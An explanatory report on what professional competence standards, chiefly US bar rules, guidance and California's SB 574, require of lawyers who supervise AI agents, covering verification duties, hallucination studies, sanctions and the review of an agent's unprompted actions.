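# What competence standards should require of professionals who supervise AI agents

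## What a professional competence standard is and how it binds

A professional competence standard is a rule stating the knowledge, skill and care a professional must bring to a task. A licensing body, a regulator or a court enforces it. Lawyers, physicians, engineers and auditors all work under such standards. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, gives the usual reason for them, which is that clients and patients need knowledge they lack and so cannot easily judge whether the advice they get is good. The standards developed around work that people did, sometimes with tools that acted only when instructed. Regulators now have to apply them to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and take actions, such as sending an email or filing a document, with limited human prompting.

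The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), a best-practice guide for the state's lawyers, describes an agent that detects when a law firm has opened a new file. Without further input from a lawyer, the agent drafts a discovery response (written answers that one side in a lawsuit owes the other before trial), emails the draft to the client for review, puts the filing deadline in the calendar and updates the firm's case records. Suppose this happens overnight, and in the morning the lawyer reads the draft, finds it sound and signs it.

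That lawyer needs to know enough law to tell whether the answers are complete and the objections proper. But the signature covers only one document, which doesn't show three of the four things the agent did. The client has already received a draft that no lawyer had checked. If the agent counted the deadline from the wrong date, the draft will look just as good. If it took a fact from another client's file, even a careful reading may not reveal it. To catch any of these problems, the lawyer also needs to know that the agent sends email unprompted, which files it can open, how it works out dates and where it records what it did, none of which a traditional bar examination tests.

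### The instruments

Several instruments together make competence compulsory. They differ in who writes them, when they apply and what a failure costs.

| Instrument | Who issues it | When it applies | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry examination | Licensing body | Before practice begins | No licence, and usually an offence to practise without one |
| Continuing education | Licensing body | At each renewal period | Suspension until the professional makes up the hours |
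| Conduct rules | State supreme courts for US lawyers; boards, councils and professional bodies elsewhere | Throughout practice | A disciplinary case |
| Standard of care in negligence | Courts, case by case | After a client or patient has suffered harm | Damages |
| Firm quality control | Regulators and standard-setters impose the duty; the firm writes the procedures | Throughout practice, across the whole firm | Adverse inspection findings, fines, cases against managers |
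| Discipline | Licensing body or court | After a complaint or report | Reprimand, suspension, loss of licence |

California's Supreme Court both amends the conduct rules for the state's lawyers and makes the final decision in serious discipline cases. It often amends the rules on a petition from the State Bar, and in April 2026 it granted one to change the rule on soliciting clients (California Courts Newsroom, 2026). The State Bar of California's *Attorney John Eastman Disbarred by the California Supreme Court* describes a discipline case that went through two levels of the State Bar Court, from a recommendation in March 2024 to a review in July 2025, before the justices disbarred the lawyer. Neither matter concerned AI, but AI cases go through the same system, and in April 2026 the State Bar publicised three discipline matters over AI misuse and fabricated authorities.

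A judge can also punish the lawyer directly, without a disciplinary case. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* describes a lawyer who filed several motions containing nonexistent cases and invented quotations from AI software. The Los Angeles judge set the fine one cent below the level at which California law requires notice to the State Bar. The consequences of a lapse in competence therefore depend a good deal on which enforcement instrument is used.

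In negligence law, the standard of care is instead the level of care a reasonable member of the profession would take, and courts largely determine it from what the profession customarily does. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* points out that a professional who departs from custom therefore takes on more liability risk, even when the departure is an improvement. Early adopters of agents could face this risk. But once most of a profession uses agents and only skims their work, a defendant could argue that skimming is customary.

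All of these instruments work on people. The same article observes that the threat of sanctions may bring a human professional back to the standard but is unlikely to change how an AI system behaves. As long as a licensed person supervises the system, the law relies on that person, and the article concludes that a properly licensed professional who is illiterate in the technology is not qualified to supervise it. An entry examination passed in 1998 is no evidence of that literacy, but continuing education could be, if it covered the tools in use.

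Conduct standards do change, though slowly. *Regulating in a Digital Age* (2026) surveyed 119 people at Canadian professional regulators in early 2024. Over half said their regulator had revised its practice standards since 2020 in response to technology, 28% said it had revised its ethics code, and 86% expected further changes to standards. The survey counted video appointments and social media as technology, as well as AI, so these figures probably overstate how ready regulators are for AI agents. The largest regulators, those with more than 10,000 registrants, were the least likely to have changed anything.

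### Binding rules and advice

Much of what regulators have written explicitly about AI agents is advice, so readers have to check the status of each text before relying on it.

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving its 2023 guidance on generative AI into the official comments on the conduct rules, and to consider adding guidance on agents. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) reported the result to the bar's trustees in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*. The State Bar produced a new version of the practical guidance, which the trustees approved in May 2026 (State Bar of California, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*), and a set of proposed comments on six rules. The guidance is a resource for lawyers and carries no penalty of its own. Comments help lawyers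 interpret a rule, but in California they are not themselves a ground for discipline. The text of the rules is binding, but it did not change, and only the Supreme Court can change it.

The legislature meanwhile went further than the bar, imposing binding requirements rather than steps lawyers "should consider". *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) describes a statute, in force from 1 January 2027, that forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify its output. They also may not file a paper containing a citation that nobody has personally verified, whatever its source.

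A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. According to the State Bar of Georgia's *Formal Advisory Opinion No. 24-1 Issued Pursuant to Bar Rule 4-403* (2026), the opinion binds every member of the bar, despite being called "advisory", because the state Supreme Court approved it on 11 August 2026. It has the same precedential authority as the court's published decisions. Florida's proposed advisory opinion on agents has no such authority. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that a committee would vote on it the following week, with a final vote likely in the spring. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the association is voluntary and licenses nobody. The principles of the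 Council on Licensure, Enforcement and Regulation (CLEAR), an association that serves regulators across many professions, are even further from enforcement. CLEAR recommends that licensing boards require professionals to demonstrate understanding of any AI tool they use, and describes its principles as "not rules".

Advice still has some force because it interprets binding rules. The Alabama State Bar holds that AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts old ones in a new setting. Any charge against a lawyer who skips a checkpoint the guide recommends would therefore be for breaching the ordinary duty of competence, not the guide itself. The guide would be evidence of what that duty requires, and a client's lawyer could try to use it the same way in a negligence suit.

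### Accountability, authority and competence

Discussions of human oversight often fail to distinguish accountability, authority and competence. An accountable person answers for the work, a person with authority can stop or change it, and a competent person can tell whether it is right.

Regulators hardly disagree about accountability. *AI in Psychology Regulation Across Six U.S. and Canadian Boards*, from ASPPB, the association of North American psychology regulators, collected views from six jurisdictions with quite different attitudes to AI. Quebec does not prohibit AI in support of practice, while Arizona has not endorsed it for diagnosis or risk assessment. All six agreed that the presence of AI does not shift accountability away from the licensed psychologist.

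That agreement leaves open whether the accountable person could have prevented the harm. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility anyway. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. All three were accountable, but the local counsel says he lacked time. He presumably knew how to look up a case, and could have declined to file. The judge seems to have allowed for his lack of time when deciding the penalty, but not when finding a violation.

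Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more exact account of what the person needs in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that oversight reduces risk when the overseer has causal power (an available action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see that the action is needed), self-control (the ability to decide on the action and follow through) and fitting intentions. Causal power requires authority that works in practice, so an overseer lacks it if the stop button does nothing or colleagues ignore objections by default. Epistemic access depends on both the overseer's competence and what the system lets them see. Self-control can fail through boredom, as when someone watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which almost nothing happens.

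On their view, the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. But a lawyer who signs off in the morning on an agent's overnight work is answerable to the bar for it, even if the lawyer could neither have seen nor stopped what the agent did. On this account, that lawyer was not an effective overseer. One could fairly reply that the lawyer chose to switch the agent on, and had both power and knowledge at that moment, but this moves the test of competence from the morning's review to the decision to deploy.

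Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. Their template for documenting oversight therefore has separate entries for overseers' abilities, authority and responsibilities. In a law firm, different people can easily have these. A paralegal might notice that the agent has emailed the wrong client but lack permission to halt it, while the partner who could halt it would not have recognised the error.

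### Three parts of oversight competence

Competence to oversee an AI agent has three parts. Domain skill is the knowledge of law, medicine, engineering or accounting that the licence certifies. Tool knowledge is an understanding of what an AI system does, what data it uses, where it fails and what it can do without being asked. Review and intervention skill is the ability to find an error in the work at hand and do something useful about it in time.

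Regulators already ask about all of these, though not under those names. Meranda Marrin, a member of New Mexico's psychology board, told ASPPB that the board would want to know whether a psychologist really understood the tool's limitations, reviewed its output appropriately and stayed within the bounds of competence. California's guidance makes a coarser distinction, between a reasonable understanding of the system before deployment and the independent professional judgement needed to review, verify and correct its output. That judgement still combines knowledge of the field with the ability to spot errors, and a lawyer who knows the rule on privilege may miss a breach of it on page nine of a fluent draft. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) separates the two abilities, noting that the overseer's role typically goes either to domain experts or to people trained specifically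 to detect AI failures.

Gaube and colleagues break the reviewing part down further. For monitoring to work, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention then requires a person able to act and an action that is still feasible. In the overnight case, the record of the email to the client might be in a log the lawyer never opens. The lawyer might also open the log and miss the line, or see the line and mistake it for a routine notice. Even if the lawyer understands it at once, it is too late to stop the email.

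Professionals can miss errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to overlook its errors, because a machine produced it. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of people using the automated answer "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". CLEAR links the problem to weak tool knowledge, arguing that the bias grows and errors go undetected when professionals use tools they cannot interpret. That is plausible, but tool knowledge can't be the whole remedy, because a professional who knows that a system sometimes invents citations still has to identify the invented one. How often trained people do so needs to be measured.

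### Tools that answer and tools that act

According to the Alabama State Bar, generative AI needs a human to act on what it produces, and its typical risk is a false statement in the text, whereas an agent's typical risk is an unsupervised error with real consequences. A lawyer using generative AI can read the draft before anything happens, but with an agent, somebody has to build in a pause for that review.

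Errors are also harder to undo. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that rolling a system back requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and that for consequential, irreversible actions there may be none. Agents can work faster than a person can follow, sometimes by using other agents. The proposed Florida opinion gives the example of calendar management, in which an agent with broad access could set others to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify attendees and draft agendas. Each task carries its own risks, and the lawyer has to understand them all. The lawyer therefore needs to know more about the tool. Under California's guidance, a lawyer is expected to understand how autonomous the system is, when it may act without prompting, what data it can reach and what safeguards prevent errors, and the duty of oversight increases with autonomy.

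Putting a "human in the loop", meaning a person who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs, does not by itself determine what that person oversees or how well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several roles the person might have, including setting the goal, approving a plan, watching the work as it runs and inspecting the finished product. Each role gives a different view of the work and a different workload. The paper recommends measuring whether the overseer detects problems and intervenes well, instead of checking for an approval button. Requiring approval also limits when an agent can work. The Alabama guide advises lawyers to require a documented human checkpoint before an agent takes any action on a client matter. A firm that followed this advice strictly would have a safer system, but the agent could do little overnight,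 when nobody is there to approve its actions.

Existing rules offer two models, the supervision of people and the careful use of bounded tools, and regulators disagree about where agents belong. Alabama treats AI as a non-lawyer assistant, to be supervised much like a paralegal. Oregon's bar, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), applies the same supervision rule to the company that provides the agent and does not treat the agent as an assistant. Neither model fits well, because an agent can't lose its job over a bad mistake as a paralegal can, and unlike a legal database, it can email a client on its own initiative. California's committee thinks existing duties, with new comments, will do for now, but concedes that the rules themselves may need to be amended. Whether existing rules can cover agents depends on what they require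 in each profession and whether the people they bind can meet those requirements.

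## Lawyers: knowing the tool and checking its output

American lawyers' duty to understand their tools comes from a comment on the American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rule 1.1, which requires competent representation. Lawyers were already expected under the comment to keep up with changes in the law and its practice, and in August 2012 the ABA extended this to "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The ABA is a voluntary body and can't discipline anyone, but most states base their conduct rules on its Model Rules, and about forty have adopted the technology wording or something close to it.

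The comment does not name any technology or set a required level of understanding. For a decade this hardly mattered in legal research, because databases might miss cases but did not invent them. *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in a New York federal court in June 2023, made the gap obvious. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing the airline, used ChatGPT to research a brief, and six of the decisions it supplied did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and accepted its answer that it was. When the judge ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a single $5,000 fine on Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the brief.

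Schwartz testified that he did not know ChatGPT could fabricate cases, which is a failure of tool knowledge. He also failed at verification, which means checking an output against something independent of the system that produced it, because he only asked ChatGPT again. The court fined the lawyers largely for what they did after others had questioned the cases, so *Mata* is weaker authority than its fame suggests for punishing a single unchecked brief. But it did establish that ignorance of the tool is a poor excuse, and the Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (Advisory Opinion 202505, 2025) uses the case to make that point.

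The ABA's ethics committee responded in July 2024 with Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI. The opinion created no new duties. Ryan Groff, a lecturer on legal technology interviewed by the ABA Journal, thinks that was right because lawyers already had to understand the technology they used. He said "we're not supposed to have to rewrite the rules" for each new technology. But a New York City Bar Association committee called in August 2026 for a national AI framework in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

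### What a reasonable understanding covers

Opinion 512 calls for a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool a lawyer uses. The lawyer need not become an AI expert and may rely on other people's expertise, but must keep that understanding current as the tool changes. Washington's bar adopts a similar standard, quoting a legal technology writer who says competence "does not mean perfection, expertise, or paranoia" but does require a baseline understanding and reasonable proficiency.

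Washington's opinion is more helpful to a lawyer deciding what to find out. For a consumer product, the lawyer should look for features that are harmless at home but dangerous in an office, such as a smart speaker that listens for commands by default and may let its maker overhear a client. For a product sold to law firms, the Washington State Bar Association expects the lawyer to read the contract and make sure its confidentiality terms meet the lawyer's own duty. The lawyer should also ask what the vendor does with the data and whether it has kept such promises before. To judge whether the tool suits the task, the lawyer may need to ask how the developer trained it and whether the training data could skew the results. The lawyer should repeat these checks periodically, with technical help if the questions are beyond the lawyer's expertise.

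A lawyer can answer most of these questions by checking a contract or a settings menu. It is harder to find out how often the tool is wrong on the kind of question that lawyer asks. Neither bar body requires the lawyer to know this error rate, even though the amount of checking a lawyer can sensibly skip depends on it.

The Washington opinion also describes a hypothetical junior associate, Amanda, who drafts a motion with a new research tool, makes minor edits and passes it to a partner. When the partner asks about the research, Amanda mentions only "advanced AI technology". The bar faults Amanda for not investigating the tool and not verifying the cases it supplied, and warns that the partner, despite having asked, might face a charge of inadequate supervision. A reviewer who didn't use the tool needs to know which parts of a draft came from it and what anyone has checked, and ought to treat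 a vague answer as a warning.

### How much checking is enough

Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must independently verify depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer wants an AI summary of a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller subset, and found its summaries accurate when comparing them with the contracts by hand, the lawyer need not necessarily read the whole set. The committee adds that a tool designed for legal practice may need less checking, particularly where the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results.

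The two allowances rest on different evidence. The first depends on a test that the lawyer has run on the same sort of documents. The test has limits, since the committee sets no sample size and a tool that gets one in ten contracts wrong could still handle twenty without error, but it does measure the tool's performance. The second depends on who the product is for and how it has seemed to perform, and a Stanford study raises doubts about that kind of evidence.

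Magesh, Surani and colleagues released *Hallucination-Free?* in May 2024 and published it in a journal the following year. They put about 200 questions, fixed in advance, to three products from the two dominant legal publishers and to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The legal products used retrieval, meaning they searched a database of real legal documents and wrote an answer from what they found. Some questions were ordinary research questions. Others depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, covered simple facts about a case, or contained a false premise, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case *Obergefell*, when she had joined the majority. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted one as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or the facts or cited a source that did not support it.

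By that count, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33 percent, and GPT-4, without a legal database, on 43 percent. Ask Practical Law AI's low figure makes it look better than it was, because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions.

The ABA committee was right that a legal product can deserve more trust than a general one, at least as the products stood in 2024. But an error in one of every three or six answers is far too many for a lawyer to skip checking, whoever built the tool. Retrieval makes a tool less likely to cite an imaginary case, but the cases it cites may still not support its claims. A lawyer who has learned from *Mata* only to confirm that each case exists would miss many of these errors.

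Experience doesn't justify the allowance either, unless it includes checking the tool's output. A lawyer who has used a product for a year and verified its answers has good grounds for an opinion about it, but one who hasn't verified them knows only that nobody complained. Opinion 512 requires a "reasonable basis", which one could read to exclude the second lawyer, but the text leaves it to lawyers to notice the difference.

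In the committee's defence, it allowed lawyers to check less, but not to skip checking altogether. The Stanford researchers also chose many of their questions because they were likely to cause trouble, so 17 to 33 percent is not the error rate a firm would see on its daily work. The products are also two and a half years older now than when they were tested.

Newer measurements are more favourable. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a comparison of three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers working without AI on about 200 legal research questions. The AI systems scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial in which law students did realistic legal tasks with a retrieval-based legal tool, with an OpenAI reasoning model, or unaided.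 Students using the legal tool produced about as many hallucinations as unaided students, while those using the reasoning model, which had no retrieval, produced more. Midpage, which makes one of the research products Vals tested, has urged California's regulators not to discourage tools that can help lawyers meet their duties. Midpage has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is a fair one, because a rule that treats AI as uniquely unreliable would be hard to defend if unaided lawyers make more mistakes.

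These results weaken the case for checking AI work more severely than a colleague's, but they don't justify checking it lightly, because a score in the seventies still leaves many mistakes to find. None of them gives a current error rate for a particular product on a particular firm's questions, which a lawyer needs to apply the sliding scale. A lawyer can get that rate only by testing, as in the contracts example.

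### California's two drafts

California has tried to specify in its conduct rules how much checking competence requires, and it changed its answer within three months. On 22 August 2025 the state Supreme Court, through its clerk, asked the State Bar to consider new comments on AI, including agents (Navarrete, 2025, *Comments for the Rules of Professional Conduct*).

The bar's ethics committee, COPRAC, approved a first draft on 13 March 2026 and invited comments until 4 May. The main addition to the competence rule was a comment requiring lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" of technology used in representing a client. As LawSites (2026) pointed out, the draft had no exception for routine tasks or low-stakes matters. Read literally, it would require the lawyer in the ABA's example to verify every contract summary the firm relied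 on, however well the tool had done in testing.

COPRAC replaced that wording on 12 June. The new comment, published by the State Bar of California, requires a lawyer who uses technology to apply professional judgment to "all aspects of that use", including what goes into the tool and what comes out. It still expressly requires verification, but only of legal authorities. When citing them to clients or other parties, the lawyer must check that they exist and are accurate. For courts, the comment refers to the duty of candour in rule 3.3, where another proposed comment requires lawyers to ensure that no cited authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context.

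Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the revision as broadening the competence requirements, and their scope did grow. The March draft covered the tool's output, while the June draft also covers the lawyer's input and, presumably, the choice of tool, its settings and its permissions. This is an improvement for agents, because much of what can go wrong follows from decisions made before there is any output to read. But the redraft requires less of the lawyer at each point. Exercising judgment about a summary might mean checking it against the source, or deciding on reasonable grounds that it doesn't need checking. The lawyer no longer has any express duty to verify a factual chronology, a damages calculation or a deadline.

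COPRAC changed two of the other five rules in the same round. The March draft had required lawyers to tell clients about AI use that posed a significant risk or materially affected the representation. Under the June draft, lawyers would evaluate throughout a case what they should tell clients, but the draft does not specify when they must tell them. The revised confidentiality rule would treat putting client information into an AI tool as revealing it if that created a "substantial" risk of misuse, rather than a "material" one. According to the State Bar of California, the proposals on candour, firm policies and the supervision of non-lawyer staff did not change.

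### Must the lawyer retrace every step?

Joe Stephens, who works for a company selling services to litigators, argued in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (2026) that the competence comment could not work for agents. Stephens gives the example of an agent told to find gaps in an opponent's brief, research counterarguments and draft a response. The agent makes many decisions along the way that the lawyer never sees. If the lawyer has to verify only the final draft, errors in those decisions may survive, but having to verify every step amounts to redoing the work by hand, which removes the gain from using the agent.

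The article appeared in July but quotes the March wording, which referred to outputs and not to steps, so its stricter reading was never the natural one. The objection fits the June text better, because "all aspects" could include the steps. The second half of the dilemma also assumes that checking takes as much work as producing, which isn't true of much legal work. Finding the one useful decision among thousands may take a day, but reading it to confirm that it supports the point takes twenty minutes. An error in the agent's search strategy matters if it leads to a bad citation, which reading will reveal, or causes the agent to miss a relevant decision, which reading won't reveal. The objection is strongest for omissions, because the lawyer may have to search a large set of documents again to confirm that the agent overlooked nothing.

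Morris (2026), a lawyer, takes a position between the two readings in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, filed on the last day of the second consultation. Morris accepts that competence extends beyond the final text but thinks "all aspects" might oblige lawyers to reconstruct computations that nobody can meaningfully inspect. Morris proposes requiring review of the material aspects instead, expressly including recommendations, decisions and actions. The review needed would then depend on the importance of the task, the system's autonomy and access, the traceability and reliability of its information, whether anyone outside will rely on the result, and the foreseeable consequences of error.

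Morris keeps Opinion 512's sliding scale but uses better criteria. Traceability and consequences replace the question of whether a product is "legal," and they bear more directly on whether an error will go undetected and do harm. The weakness is that the lawyer still judges what is material, often before knowing what the agent did. An agent's choice to search one folder and not another looks immaterial until a missing document turns up in the folder it skipped.

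The overnight agent from the first section, which entered a filing deadline in the calendar, shows how much the wordings differ. The table includes SB 574, a statute the legislature passed a few weeks after the second consultation closed.

| Text | What it covers | What the lawyer must do | If the agent enters a wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft comment | Any output used in representing a client | Independently review and verify it, and exercise judgment | The lawyer should have verified the date, if a calendar entry is an "output" |
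| June 2026 redraft | All aspects of using the technology | Exercise judgment; verify cited authorities | Covered, but with no express duty to verify |
| Morris's version | Material inputs, outputs, recommendations, decisions and actions | Exercise judgment, with review in proportion to risk | A missed deadline can lose a case, so close review |
| SB 574, in force from January 2027 | Generative AI outputs, and every citation in a court paper | Take reasonable steps to verify outputs; personally verify citations | Reasonable steps, if generative AI produced the date |

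### What happened after the comments closed

The second consultation ended on 6 August 2026. After the legislature had sent SB 574 to the governor, Miller's *Use AI?* still described California policymakers as "advancing enhanced rules". Only the Supreme Court can adopt the comments, and neither it nor the State Bar seems to have announced a decision since. For now, California lawyers have the unamended rules and the bar's 2026 guidance.

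The legislature moved faster. The Assembly passed SB 574 by 75 votes to 0 on 31 August (Farella Braun + Martel, *SB 574 Advances*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says the law stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, to AI. The governor added the word "fully". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids delegating "the practice of law" to generative AI and does not define the phrase. Farella Braun + Martel, a San Francisco law firm, doubts that the ban will deter lawyers from using AI as a tool.

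An earlier version of the citation clause barred any citation that the responsible attorney had not "personally read and verified", language close to that of a California appeal court in a 2025 sanctions case. The final version omits "read and", so a lawyer could now argue that confirming a case through a citation database is enough. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, quoted by Carolino, think reasonable verification may mean confirming that the authority exists, remains good law and supports the proposition. The last of these seems hard to do without reading at least part of the case.

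The section containing the clause also exempts discovery requests and responses. The overnight agent's draft was a discovery response, so the statute's strictest checking rule would not apply to it, but the duty to take reasonable steps would. Lawyers must also disclose generative AI use to the court for every document they submit.

### When a lapse becomes a disciplinary matter

Whatever the final wording of the comments, they will interpret a rule that is unusually hard to violate. Under the Model Rule, a lawyer "shall provide" competent representation, so one negligent failure is on its face a violation, even if regulators rarely pursue it. California's rule 1.1(a) instead prohibits lawyers from "intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly" failing to perform competently. Suppose a lawyer trusts an AI summary of a lease, misses a termination clause and costs the client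 a lot of money. If this was a single act of ordinary negligence, the client can sue for malpractice, but the lawyer has not broken California's rule 1.1.

The March draft's new comment text would help define competence in California, but LawSites overstated its effect in expecting it to make AI duties part of "the enforceable rules". The State Bar would still have to show that a lawyer fell short of competence in one of the four ways the rule lists. The candour rule has a similar gap, because it prohibits *knowingly* misquoting authority, and most lawyers caught with invented cases did not know the cases were invented.

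The threshold may matter less as warnings accumulate. A lawyer who filed unchecked ChatGPT citations in early 2023 could plausibly claim an innocent mistake. After years of publicity and direct notices from the bar, the same conduct looks much more like recklessness. Agents also make "repeatedly" less clear. A lawyer who sets one up badly once may get the same wrong deadline in forty matters, and the rule doesn't specify whether that counts as one failure or forty.

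SB 574 may bypass the threshold. A lawyer could breach its duty to take reasonable steps without acting recklessly or repeatedly, and the State Bar would handle violations, according to Captain Compliance, a privacy-software vendor that analysed the bill. If the bar treats a breach of the statute as misconduct in its own right, one careless failure to verify could lead to discipline from January 2027, even though the competence rule would excuse it. It is not yet clear how the bar and its court will reconcile the statute with the rule.

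Lawyers already face discipline for fabricated citations under existing rules. In November 2023 Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill for breaching rules on competence and diligence, among others, after he filed a motion with fictitious citations from ChatGPT. He had also blamed an intern when the judge asked about the citations, so the penalty was not for poor checking alone. In July 2026 a California State Bar judge declined to send a lawyer accused of citing nonexistent, AI-drafted authorities to the bar's alternative discipline programme. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports that the judge was unsure there could be any grounds for such a referral.

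### Sanctions and training

Courts have acted far more often than licensing bodies. *SB 574* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, cites a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. The database then listed 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-hallucinated content, most often fake citations. It is international and includes people representing themselves, so it is not a count of sanctioned lawyers. It also omits false citations that nobody noticed and does not record how many filings used AI without trouble. Still, it shows that three years of publicity after *Mata* did not stop the problem.

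In a California case mentioned in the same analysis, 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's ChatGPT-assisted appeal brief were fabricated. The appeal court fined the lawyer $10,000 in September 2025. Two months earlier, a federal judge in Alabama had concluded in *Johnson v. Dunn* that fines were not deterring anyone. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Florida's Supreme Court has since amended its court rules to expressly authorise sanctions for fabricated or inaccurately cited authorities from 15 June 2026, the ABA Journal reports.

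Nearly all of this concerns citations in court filings, where an opponent has a motive to look them up and a judge can do so in minutes. The errors that Magesh and colleagues found most worrying, in which a real case is cited for something it does not say, take longer to expose. An AI error in a private advice letter may never reach anybody able to recognise it. Sanctions therefore put the most pressure on lawyers to make the easiest check, and California's June draft has the same emphasis, since its only express duty to verify applies to cited authority.

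Training could cover the rest, but little of it is compulsory. Florida requires three hours of technology courses every three years, California requires one hour, and New York requires one credit in cybersecurity and data protection every two years. A lawyer can meet any of these requirements without studying generative AI or practising how to find its errors. The State Bar of California (2026) has told lawyers with managerial or supervisory authority to provide reasonable AI policies, training and oversight, which leaves the content to each firm. The State Bar's own contribution, according to its *Agenda Item 6.3*, is "educational outreach".

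Some judges order AI training as part of a sanction. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, a Texas federal case from November 2024, the judge ordered a lawyer who had cited nonexistent cases in a brief to pay $2,000 and take a course on generative AI in legal practice. The training requirement came after the brief had reached the court.

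## Lawyers: delegating work to an agent that acts

Checking citations protects a lawyer against the error that courts punish most, but it does nothing about an email that an agent has already sent. In the Alabama State Bar's example, an overnight agent takes five steps without asking anyone. The Alabama bar does not discuss each step separately, but its advice and the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) together imply roughly the following.

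| Step | What the lawyer must know | What the lawyer should authorise | What the lawyer must review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the new file | What event starts the agent, and whether it can start before the firm has checked for conflicts of interest | Which kinds of matter it may work on | The list of matters it has started |
| Drafts the response | Which documents it reads, and whether it can open other clients' files | Access to this client's file only | The answers against the client's documents, the objections, and anything privileged |
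| Emails the client | Whether it can send without approval, and where it gets the address | Preparing the email, but not sending it | Text, recipient and attachments, before sending |
| Calendars the deadline | Which court's rules it applies, and which date it counts from | Proposing an entry | The date, worked out afresh from the request |
| Updates the case system | Which fields it can change, and who relies on them | Adding labelled entries, without overwriting old ones | The log of changes |

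An agent that reacts to new files treats each one as an instruction to start work, unless somebody has limited it. But a firm may open a file before it has finished checking for conflicts, or before it has agreed to take the case. A paralegal would probably ask before starting work.

The draft is closest to work lawyers already know how to review. In federal court, a party usually has 30 days after service to answer the other side's written questions. The client signs the answers under oath, the lawyer signs the objections, and the client generally loses any objection the lawyer doesn't raise in time. So the lawyer has to compare the answers with the client's documents and think about what the draft leaves out.

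Emailing the client is the step most likely to do irreversible harm. A client who gets a polished document from a law firm will assume that a lawyer has read it, and may sign it. California lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. Alabama's checklist has lawyers confirm that they reviewed any AI-generated message to a client before it went out. Robert reports that Florida's proposed opinion also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program. That is worth doing, but a client who knows that software wrote the email still can't tell whether the objections are sound.

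A wrong calendar entry does no harm at first, and the lawyer can correct it at any time before the deadline passes, but nobody has much reason to look at it until then. If the other side has sent requests for admission, which ask a party to concede particular facts, the federal rules treat each fact as admitted when no answer arrives in time. One miscounted date could therefore lose the case, although working it out again takes only a minute or two.

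Errors in the case system spread because other people and agents rely on it. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* describes how one agent may treat another's mistake as fact and take an irreversible action based on it before anyone reviews the whole chain. If the discovery agent records that the response has gone to the client for approval, a paralegal might reasonably infer that a lawyer has cleared it.

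### Rule 5.3 and its change of title

The ABA wrote Model Rule 5.3 for paralegals, secretaries, investigators and other nonlawyers who work for lawyers. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* is typical. Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving "reasonable assurance" that a nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's professional obligations. A lawyer with direct supervisory authority over the nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with those obligations.

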